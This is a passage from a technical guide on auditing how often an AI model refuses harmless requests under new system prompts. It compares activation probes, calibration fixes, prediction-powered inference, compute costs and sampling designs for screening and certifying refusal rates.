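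Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a newly fitted logistic curve, cut the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible step function, cut it only to 0.234, probably because it was fitted on only about 100 examples. The final test also used about 100 examples, split into ten bins. With so few per bin, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of about 0.1 if its predictions were evenly spread, so the rescaled probes may have been better calibrated than 0.135 suggests.

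In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes on Llama 3.3 70B mostly underestimated how often a conversation was high-stakes, as judged by GPT-4o, despite an average AUC above 0.91 on six unfamiliar datasets. To find the conversations the probe was least sure about, the researchers took those with scores closest to the median rather than 0.5.

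Probes can also be well calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of at most 0.010 on four kinds of text, in a small analysis. Any detector that is confident and nearly always right will have a low calibration error, so an easy task may explain part of this result. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared types of probe for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. With 600 training examples per domain, logistic regression was the best calibrated, and small neural networks were substantially worse.

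*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes to estimate how likely a language model judge's verdicts are to be correct. The probes were better calibrated than the alternatives on tasks with objective answers, but the judge had first written down how uncertain it was. None of these studies tested whether a refusal probe stays calibrated when the system prompt changes.

### How a new system prompt breaks calibration

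Suppose a probe predicts a 90% chance of refusal for half the requests and 10% for the other half, so its estimate of the refusal rate is 50%. These predictions were accurate under the old system prompt. A new, more permissive prompt lowers the true log-odds of every request by 1.5, and the probe misses the change:

| Requests | Predicted log-odds | Predicted chance | True log-odds | True chance |
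|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2.2 | 90% | 0.7 | 67% |
| Second half | −2.2 | 10% | −3.7 | 2% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | | **35%** |

The estimate is now 15 points too high, but a test of ranking would not reveal this because the requests are still in the right order. This is the kind of error to expect if a probe misses a change in the model's readiness to refuse, which is mainly what system prompts changed in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment.

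### Refitting the intercept

The simplest repair keeps the probe's weights and adds a constant δ to every score. The auditor samples replies to a few requests under the new system prompt and chooses δ so that the predicted number of refusals among them equals the observed number:

sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(score + δ)) over the correction sample = number of refusals

This is also the maximum-likelihood value of δ. Suppose the auditor samples 40 replies, 20 from each half of the requests, and finds 14 refusals. The solution is δ = −1.47, close to the true shift of −1.5, and the new estimate of the refusal rate is 35%. The standard error of this estimate is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for an estimate that ignores the probe and uses 40 randomly chosen requests.

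Adding one constant corrects the probe only if the system prompt shifts the log-odds of refusal equally for every request. If a prompt makes the model refuse off-topic questions but doesn't change how it handles gardening questions, the refitted probe will predict too many refusals of gardening questions and too few of off-topic ones. The average prediction will still be about right for the mix of requests that the auditor randomly sampled for the correction, because refitting makes the errors in that sample sum to zero. If customers later ask a larger share of off-topic questions, the estimate will be too low.

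Refitting both the slope and the intercept accounts for a system prompt that makes refusals more or less predictable, but estimating two numbers well takes more replies.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second fix corrects the average directly, without changing the probe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* as a general way to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, a much older tool from survey sampling.

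The auditor takes activation readings for N requests and averages the probe's outputs q. For a separate random sample of n requests from the same population, the auditor takes readings and also samples replies. With y equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

estimate = (average of q over the N requests) + (average of y − q over the n requests)

This estimate is unbiased. Its first part has expected value E[q], and its second has expected value E[y] − E[q] because the correction sample comes from the same population. The sum is E[y], which is the refusal rate R(s). This holds even if the probe is uncalibrated or inaccurate.

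The correction sample must be random. If the auditor samples replies only to requests that look borderline, the average error on those requests may differ considerably from the average error on the rest. The auditor must also fit the probe on separate data, since a probe's errors are unusually small on the examples used to fit it. The method doesn't correct the judge's errors, so if the judge misses a third of refusals, the corrected estimate will leave them out too.

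The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(y − q)/n + Var(q)/N

For the system prompt in the table above, we have N = 10,000 readings and n = 200 sampled replies. By chance, 110 requests in the correction sample have predictions of 90% and only 90 have predictions of 10%. The model refuses 73 of the first group and 2 of the second. The replies alone give a refusal rate of 75/200 = 37.5%, which is too high partly because the sample contains too many requests the model is likely to refuse.

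The average prediction in the correction sample is 54%, so the average error is 37.5 − 54 = −16.5 points. The average prediction across the 10,000 readings is 50%, so the corrected estimate is 50 − 16.5 = 33.5%. The true rate is 34.6%. In the correction sample, y − q has a variance of 0.139, and q has a variance of 0.16 across the readings. The standard error is √(0.139/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 points for the replies alone. Without the probe, the same precision would take about 330 replies.

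In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems using human ratings and automatic scores, repeatedly drawing small samples from datasets that humans had rated in full. Without the correction, 95% intervals computed from the scores of one automatic metric based on a language model contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Those intervals were very narrow because there were many scores, but they were often centered too far from the true difference to include it. The prediction-powered intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

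### How many replies the predictions save

If the predictions are poor, Var(y − q) can be larger than Var(y), and the correction makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++ (2023)* therefore gives the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = (average of y over the n requests) + λ × (average of q over the N requests − average of q over the n requests)

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the probe. With λ = 1, it is the estimate described above. The term in the second pair of brackets has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. When N is so large that the readings add no noticeable error, the variance is:

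variance = [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y,q) + λ² Var(q)] / n

This is smallest at λ = Cov(y,q)/Var(q). Substituting that value, and writing ρ for the correlation between q and y across requests, gives:

smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) Var(y) / n

An auditor who uses the predictions needs only 1 − ρ² times as many replies for the same precision. Instead of 1,000 replies, the auditor needs 360 if the correlation ρ is 0.8 and 750 if it is 0.5. The reduction is smaller when the number of readings is limited. By Gao and colleagues' formula, it is ρ²N/(n + N) for n replies and N further readings, so with 200 replies, 800 further readings and a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 51% instead of 64%.

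How much sampling the probe saves depends on how well its outputs correlate with refusals across requests under a single system prompt. Suppose a probe gives every request under a system prompt the same output q, the exact refusal rate. Its estimates correlate perfectly with the true rates across system prompts. But q is the same in both averages and cancels out, so the corrected estimate equals the sampled one. An auditor who doesn't know in advance that the probe is perfect therefore needs as many sampled completions as they would without it.

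The garden centre's harmfulness score, by contrast, did not change when a stricter system prompt raised refusals, but it ranked the four requests correctly within each prompt. Used as the prediction on a large population in which those four kinds of request are equally common, it would reduce the number of replies needed by about 65% under the old prompt and 40% under the stricter one. A score that cannot predict the effect of a system prompt can therefore still be useful with a correction sample. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues ranked automatic translation metrics by how many human ratings each would save, the ranking was closer to one based on single translations than to one based on overall system scores.

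Randomness in the replies also limits the saving. For one reply per request, the largest possible value is:

largest ρ² = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1−p)])

The earlier sample plan used variances of 0.15 between requests and 0.06 from random replies. With these variances, even a perfect probe saves at most 0.15/0.21, or 71%. In the example with predictions of 90% and 10%, the probe separates the two groups perfectly, but its correlation with single replies is only 0.68.

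### Evidence from other evaluations

This limit is one reason to be careful with results from other kinds of evaluation, where the predictions often come from a judge that has seen the reply. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimated models' accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as each difficulty level in a mathematics benchmark. Their auxiliary signals included judges' scores, comparisons with other models and the model's own stated confidence. Across eight benchmarks, they report efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times, equivalent to needing 63% to 91% fewer trusted labels.

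An activation reading taken before the reply is unlikely to match the upper end of that range. Zhang and colleagues' approach is still useful to an auditor who wants a refusal rate for each topic, because it fits the weight on the predictions separately for each group. This helps because a probe might be informative about requests involving poisons but almost useless for homework questions.

Another use is closer to testing system prompts. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examined whether language models gave substantively different answers to election questions when told about the user's demographics or political views. GPT-5 mini rated the differences cheaply, and human annotators supplied a smaller set of trusted ratings. Each pair of prompt variations was a separate task with few human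 ratings, much as each new system prompt would have few sampled replies.

Emmenegger and colleagues show that pooling the corrections from several system prompts introduces bias when the errors differ. In the garden centre's validation results, for example, the average correction for the five system prompts other than "gardening questions only" is −4 points. Applying it to the activation estimate of 12% for the gardening prompt would give 8%, but the sampled rate was 31%.

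They learn the general relationship between predictions and outcomes from the other tasks, then correct the remaining error using only the current task's labels. They prove that, in large samples, shifting or rescaling the predictions brings no gain beyond choosing the best λ, so only a nonlinear adjustment can help further. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise found in a simulation that recalibrating distorted scores before the correction made the estimate more precise. Refitting the intercept shifts the log-odds, which changes the probabilities nonlinearly, so an auditor could do this first and then apply prediction-powered inference.

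*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results. An auditor who keeps adding replies until the estimate falls below a limit violates that assumption and needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

### Comparing two system prompts

The auditor can compare two drafts by applying the same formula to differences. For each request, y becomes the refusal outcome under one draft minus the outcome under the other, and q becomes the difference between the two predictions. Gao and colleagues found that using the same inputs for both systems nearly always helped. Using separate inputs increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

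However, activation readings save less in such comparisons if the system prompts are similar. In the earlier example of two prompts with correlated refusal chances, the true difference between the prompts had a variance of 0.03 across requests, and randomness in the replies added 0.12. Even a perfect probe could save at most 0.03/0.15, or 20%, of the replies. With five replies to each request under each prompt, the random part falls to 0.024 and a perfect probe could save up to 56% of the requests.

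### Very small correction samples

The best weight λ depends on a covariance that the auditor has to estimate from the sampled replies. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost of doing so. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, using the predictions improves the estimate only if:

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50 labels. Refusals are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide.

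Intervals are a bigger problem, because they are too narrow if the auditor uses the same replies to choose λ and to compute the standard error. On a dataset of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Their remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels in half, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias but raises the required correlation with 20 labels to 0.35.

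An auditor who has already tested several system prompts can instead fix λ at the value that worked best on those. A weight chosen without looking at the new replies can't bias the estimate. A poor choice makes the estimate less precise and the interval correspondingly wider.

### Refusal rates near zero

If the true refusal rate is 0.3%, a random correction sample of 200 replies has a 55% chance of containing no refusals. Refitting the intercept then fails, because the best-fitting value of δ is minus infinity and the estimated rate is zero.

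Prediction-powered inference can be misleading when the correction sample contains no refusals. Suppose the average prediction is 0.4% over all the readings and 0.5% in the correction sample. The estimate is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1%. If the predictions have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the usual formula gives an interval of about −0.24% to 0.04%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is too narrow because a sample without refusals can't be used to estimate how much the replies vary. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper bound of 1.5%.

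The saving may also be small when the refusal rate is low. If 1% of requests lead to refusals and no request has more than a 10% chance of refusal, even a perfect probe can save at most about 9% of the replies. It could save much more if a few requests were almost certain to be refused and the rest almost certain to be answered.

Activation readings can also help the auditor decide which requests to sample. Suppose the probe gives high scores to 5% of harmless requests. The auditor samples 150 replies at random from this group and 150 from the rest, and finds 15 refusals in the first group and none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of requests gives an estimate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%. A simple random sample of 300 requests would include about 15 from the high-scoring group and might easily contain just one or two refusals.

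This design is good for finding refusals but poor for certifying that they are rare. With zero refusals in 150 replies, the refusal rate among the low-scoring requests, which make up 95% of the total, could still be as high as 2%. To certify a limit of 1%, the auditor has to use most of the replies on requests that the probe predicts the model will answer.

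## What activation readings save, and when to use which method

A correction sample reduces the number of replies an auditor needs, but the readings that go with it also take compute. To read an activation, the auditor has to run the model over the system prompt and the request. Sampling requires the same run, plus generating a reply and judging it.

### The cost model

Suppose an auditor tests M system prompts with n requests each. Let a be the cost of processing one prompt (a system prompt plus a request), g the cost of generating one reply, and j the cost of judging it. Fitting a probe takes F labelled replies, which the auditor pays for once per model:

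cost of sampling = M × n × (a + g + j)

cost of reading = M × n × a + F × (a + g + j)

Take 1,000 system prompts with 200 requests each. Every system prompt has 500 tokens, every request 200 and every reply 300. Leaving aside the cost of fitting, the two methods need:

| | Reading activations | Sampling replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 140 million | 140 million |
| Prompt tokens if the system prompts are cached | 40.5 million | 40.5 million |
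| Generated tokens | 0 | 60 million |
| Judgements | 0 | 200,000 |

Caching helps because all 200 prompts for one system prompt begin with the same 500 tokens. The model can process those tokens once and reuse the saved results for all 200 requests. The total is then 1,000 × 500 tokens for the system prompts plus 200,000 × 200 for the requests. Using the same 200 requests with every system prompt doesn't reduce the total further, because a request's activations depend on the system prompt before it.

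An auditor who hosts the model can cache a prompt of this length. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) compares two programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. Because vLLM reuses text in blocks of 16 tokens, it would reuse 496 of the prompt's 500 tokens, while SGLang matches text token by token and would reuse them all.

Commercial services set their own caching rules. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that OpenAI caches prompts automatically, but only if they exceed a minimum length and their openings match exactly. Google guarantees a discount only to developers who set up the cache themselves. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for its current models, so the 500-token system prompt would be slightly too short. Anthropic suggests lengthening such prompts, but an auditor who did that would be testing a different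 system prompt.

### Why generated tokens cost more

The processor fetches the model's weights from memory once for the whole prompt, but once for each token of the reply. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that arithmetic limits how fast the processor handles the prompt, while memory limits how fast it writes the reply and leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

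Suppose a model's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB, and a processor can fetch 3,000 GB per second and do a thousand trillion operations per second. Fetching all the weights once takes 5.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per weight, takes 0.016 milliseconds. A 700-token prompt therefore takes about 11 milliseconds of arithmetic, while a 300-token reply needs 300 fetches, which take 1.6 seconds.

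That comparison exaggerates the difference for an audit. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes how servers generate many replies together, sharing each fetch among them. If the processor generates 200 replies at once, each takes only 8 milliseconds of its time, less than the prompt did. The reply still takes 1.7 times as much processor time per token. Real servers take somewhat longer because they also have to reread each reply's record of earlier tokens at every step. An auditor with 200,000 requests and no customers waiting can use large batches, so total processing time is the relevant measure, not the wait for one reply.

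The auditor should also batch requests when taking readings. *SPAD* (2025) notes that very short prompts can be limited by memory too. With the system prompt cached, each request has only 200 new tokens, and their arithmetic takes 3.2 milliseconds, less time than it takes to fetch the weights once.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured the speed of a large model on machines with eight GPUs. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each machine processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second, a ratio of 2.35. At those speeds, one machine would take 45 minutes to process the 140 million prompt tokens and another 45 to generate the 60 million output tokens. Caching would cut the prompt time to 13 minutes. Anthropic's *Pricing* suggests a larger difference between input and output, since it lists output tokens at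 five times the price of input tokens.

### What shorter replies save

An auditor can also make sampling cheaper by stopping each reply after 50 tokens, which reduces the generated tokens from 60 million to 10 million. The table shows how many times as much sampling costs as reading, before judging and fitting:

| System prompt cached? | Cost of an output token, relative to an input token | 300-token replies | 50-token replies |
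|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2.35 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No | 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Yes | 2.35 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Yes | 5 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Activation readings save the most compute when replies are long and the system prompt is cached. With 50-token replies, sampling uses at most about twice as much compute as readings, and many auditors would gladly accept that to observe what the model does.

However, a 50-token limit can cut a reply off before the model gets past an opening apology or disclaimer. To avoid this, Collu and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for their smaller models and 150 for Qwen3.6 27B, whose reasoning uses tokens before the reply begins. A short limit also cuts off the second half of a partial refusal. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, reports that partial refusals cause most of a keyword matcher's errors even when it checks the complete text.

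The auditor can correct for errors in the labels from short replies by letting a random tenth of the replies run to the end. The short-reply labels then replace the probe's predictions, and the complete replies serve as the correction sample. Because a short reply contains the model's first sentences, its label will often predict the final label better than a probe does.

### Judging and fitting

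Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in chat logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, using one call to GPT-5.4 mini for the first reply in each. At that rate, 200,000 judgements cost $60. Whether that is a large part of the bill depends on the model under test. These are the costs at Anthropic's prices for requests that can wait, without caching:

| Model | Prompts | Replies | Judging | Total |
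|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $280 | $600 | $60 | $940 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $7 | $15 | $60 | $82 |

With the cheaper model, judging accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cost. Having the model judge its own replies could save money, but *CT0* found that its model missed 48.9% of its refusals that way. A small classifier attached to the same model identified refusals with 96.5% accuracy and took 47 milliseconds per reply instead of 254.

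The one-off cost of fitting decides whether a probe is worth having at all. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 prompts, labelled from the model's actual replies, to check that probes could predict refusals. A probe for new system prompts needs more variety. Suppose the auditor fits it on 50 system prompts with 200 requests each, or 10,000 replies. Setting the two cost formulas equal gives the number of system prompts at which the probe pays for itself:

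M = (F / n) × (a + g + j) / (g + j)

If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and the cost of judging is negligible, fitting a probe breaks even with sampling at about 57 system prompts with caching and 73 without. The garden centre has only three drafts, so it should sample replies. Each new version of the model needs its own probe, so the fitting cost recurs.

An auditor who saves the activations can try different probes with little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends storing them on disk for probes that read a single layer. If each activation has 4,096 numbers stored at two bytes each, the 10,000 fitting prompts take up about 80 MB per layer and position. Saving 32 layers and five positions takes about 13 GB. Probes that read every token need far more storage. In the Gemini study, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as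 training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

### Measured savings

A probe at a middle layer saves the computation for the later layers as well as the reply, because the model can stop at the probe. Stopping halfway roughly halves the computation needed to process a request. In a search experiment on Qwen3.6 27B, Collu and colleagues cut the time per step by 60% to 72% by scoring prompts with a probe at layer 10 of 64 instead of running the whole model. Neither version generated a reply to get its score, so the saving came entirely from the skipped layers. An auditor would save the reply too, but should first check that later layers don't change the outcome, since they did change it in Zhong and Li's persona experiment.

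*CT0* gives a more direct comparison with sampling. Predicting a refusal from the prompt alone took 58 milliseconds, while generating the reply took 2.6 seconds, 45 times as long. These are delays for a single reply, and large batches would narrow the gap.

Studies of monitoring report much larger savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending only the uncertain cases to Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and led to fewer errors, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 8% in some places and 3% in another, and the lower figure fits the reported cost better.

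McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes use about a millionth of the compute that language-model monitors need. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Combining a probe with a language model typically performed as well as the language model alone, with a third to a half of the compute.

These ratios don't apply to an audit of new system prompts. Both studies count no compute for the activations because the model is already answering a user, and both compare the probe with a second model that reads the conversation. An auditor who runs the model only to take readings has to count the compute for all 40.5 million prompt tokens. In the example, this limits the saving to about eightfold, or about seventeenfold if the probe reads a layer halfway through the model.

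### Choosing a method

The best combination depends on what the auditor wants to do with the result:

| Aim | Activation readings | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rank many system prompts | Every system prompt | The extremes and a random share of the rest |
| State the rate for one system prompt | A few per reply, or more if they are free | A random correction sample |
| Certify that a rate is below a limit | None | Enough to establish the limit by themselves |

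All three assume that any probe has passed a test on held-out system prompts. If it hasn't, or if there are too few system prompts to justify fitting one, the auditor should sample completions.

### Screening many system prompts

Suppose the auditor wants to find which of the 1,000 system prompts make the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. There are 40 of them, although the auditor doesn't know that. The probe scores 25 of the 40 highly. The other 15 limit the assistant to one subject, and the probe gives them low scores because its fitting data contained few off-topic refusals:

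| | Refuses more than 20% | Refuses 20% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 highest scores | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Other 950 | 15 | 935 | 950 |

If the auditor samples replies only for the 50 system prompts with the highest scores, the screening finds 25 bad ones and misses 15. The screening still looks successful, because the auditor can't tell from the results that any were missed. Sampling more replies for the same 50 wouldn't help, because the missed system prompts scored too low to be included.

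The auditor should therefore also sample replies for some of the other 950, chosen at random. A sample of 100 has an 81% chance of including at least one of the 15 misses. If the auditor finds two misses, the estimate for all 950 is about 19, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 67. If the auditor finds none, the 95% upper limit is still about 28, by the rule of three.

The estimate is rough, but even one miss is informative because a probe's misses tend to have something in common. If the probe missed a bad system prompt that limits the assistant to gardening, the auditor can search the other prompts for similar rules and sample replies for those too. The auditor can also use the new replies the next time they fit the probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that they could improve a probe with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used.

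Sampling 200 replies for each of the 150 system prompts takes 30,000 replies. Fitting the probe takes another 10,000, so the total is 40,000, a fifth of what sampling every system prompt would take. For the 50 system prompts with the highest scores, the auditor should report the sampled rates rather than the activation estimates, because choosing the highest scores also selects the system prompts that the probe overestimates most.

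This design differs from the usual monitoring design, which sends only the conversations with uncertain scores to a model that uses more compute, as in the study by McKenzie and colleagues. The usual design works well for decisions about single conversations, but an auditor who used it would learn little about the system prompts with the highest refusal rates and would miss any that the probe had confidently scored too low.

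### Stating a rate when readings aren't free

The best size for a correction sample depends on the price of a reading. Suppose the auditor reads N requests under one system prompt and samples replies to a random n of them. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and refusals, the best weight on the predictions gives approximately:

variance = Var(y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Reading one request costs a, and generating and judging a reply costs a further g + j. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when:

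N/n = [ρ / √(1 − ρ²)] × √[(g + j)/a]

In the cached example, if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and we again ignore the cost of judging, a reply costs 7.4 times as much as a reading. With a correlation of 0.8, the auditor should take about 3.6 readings per reply, which costs 30% less than sampling alone at the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the saving is only 3%.

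Using many more readings can make the estimate more expensive than sampling alone. In the earlier example, combining 10,000 readings with 200 replies gave an estimate as precise as one from 330 replies alone, but at these prices it would cost about four times as much.

Activation readings save more when replies are long. If each reply takes 3,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, and the correlation is still 0.8, the best combination of readings and sampled completions saves about half the compute. But a probe at the end of the prompt may predict refusals less well in a model that reasons first, which would reduce the saving.

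When the model is already serving customers, activation readings can be nearly free, but so are the replies, so the only remaining cost is judging them. At $0.30 per 1,000 replies, judging 200 costs $0.06 and judging 2,000 costs $0.60, so readings save the auditor little money. They are more useful if a person has to read each reply.

### Certifying a limit

To certify a system prompt, the auditor can skip the probe and just sample replies. About 300 replies without a refusal are enough to certify a refusal rate of at most 1%, as in the earlier garden centre example. Screening with the probe first saves little, because a bad system prompt usually produces a refusal early. If its true rate is 5%, the first refusal comes after about 20 replies on average, and the auditor can stop there.

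Certifying many system prompts takes more replies per prompt than certifying one. A system prompt with a refusal rate just over 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test with 300 replies. If 200 of the 1,000 system prompts have that rate, about ten of them will pass. To be 95% confident that none of the 1,000 passes wrongly, the auditor needs about 990 replies from each, with no refusals.

A person should check each flagged reply before the auditor rejects a system prompt, since a judge with 97% specificity would flag about nine of 300 replies even if the model refused nothing.

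### Who can read activations

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. That includes the developer and anyone who hosts a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen. Customers of closed models can usually only send and receive text, so outside auditors mostly have to rely on sampling.

They can also use logs. Kireyev labelled refusals by 15 deployed models in public collections of conversations, without access to the weights or help from the providers. Two judges agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. A company that holds its own logs can measure the refusal rate under its current system prompt in the same way, but those logs can't show what the rate will be under a new prompt.

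Some services report token probabilities, which can replace an activation reading, though not always well. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its reply with "I can't" separated refused from answered prompts with an AUC of only 0.764.

It is riskier to fit a probe to an open model and use its predictions for a closed one, because models can refuse at very different rates under the same system prompts. Lei and colleagues found such differences when they tested models on off-topic questions.

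A better option is for the developer to take the readings and give the auditor a score for each request. The auditor can then use a correction sample to remove any bias in the scores. The developer has to hand over all the scores before the auditor chooses which requests to sample. Otherwise the developer could adjust the scores for those requests and bias the estimate. The auditor also has to sample the replies independently and confirm that they come from the same model and system prompt as the scores.
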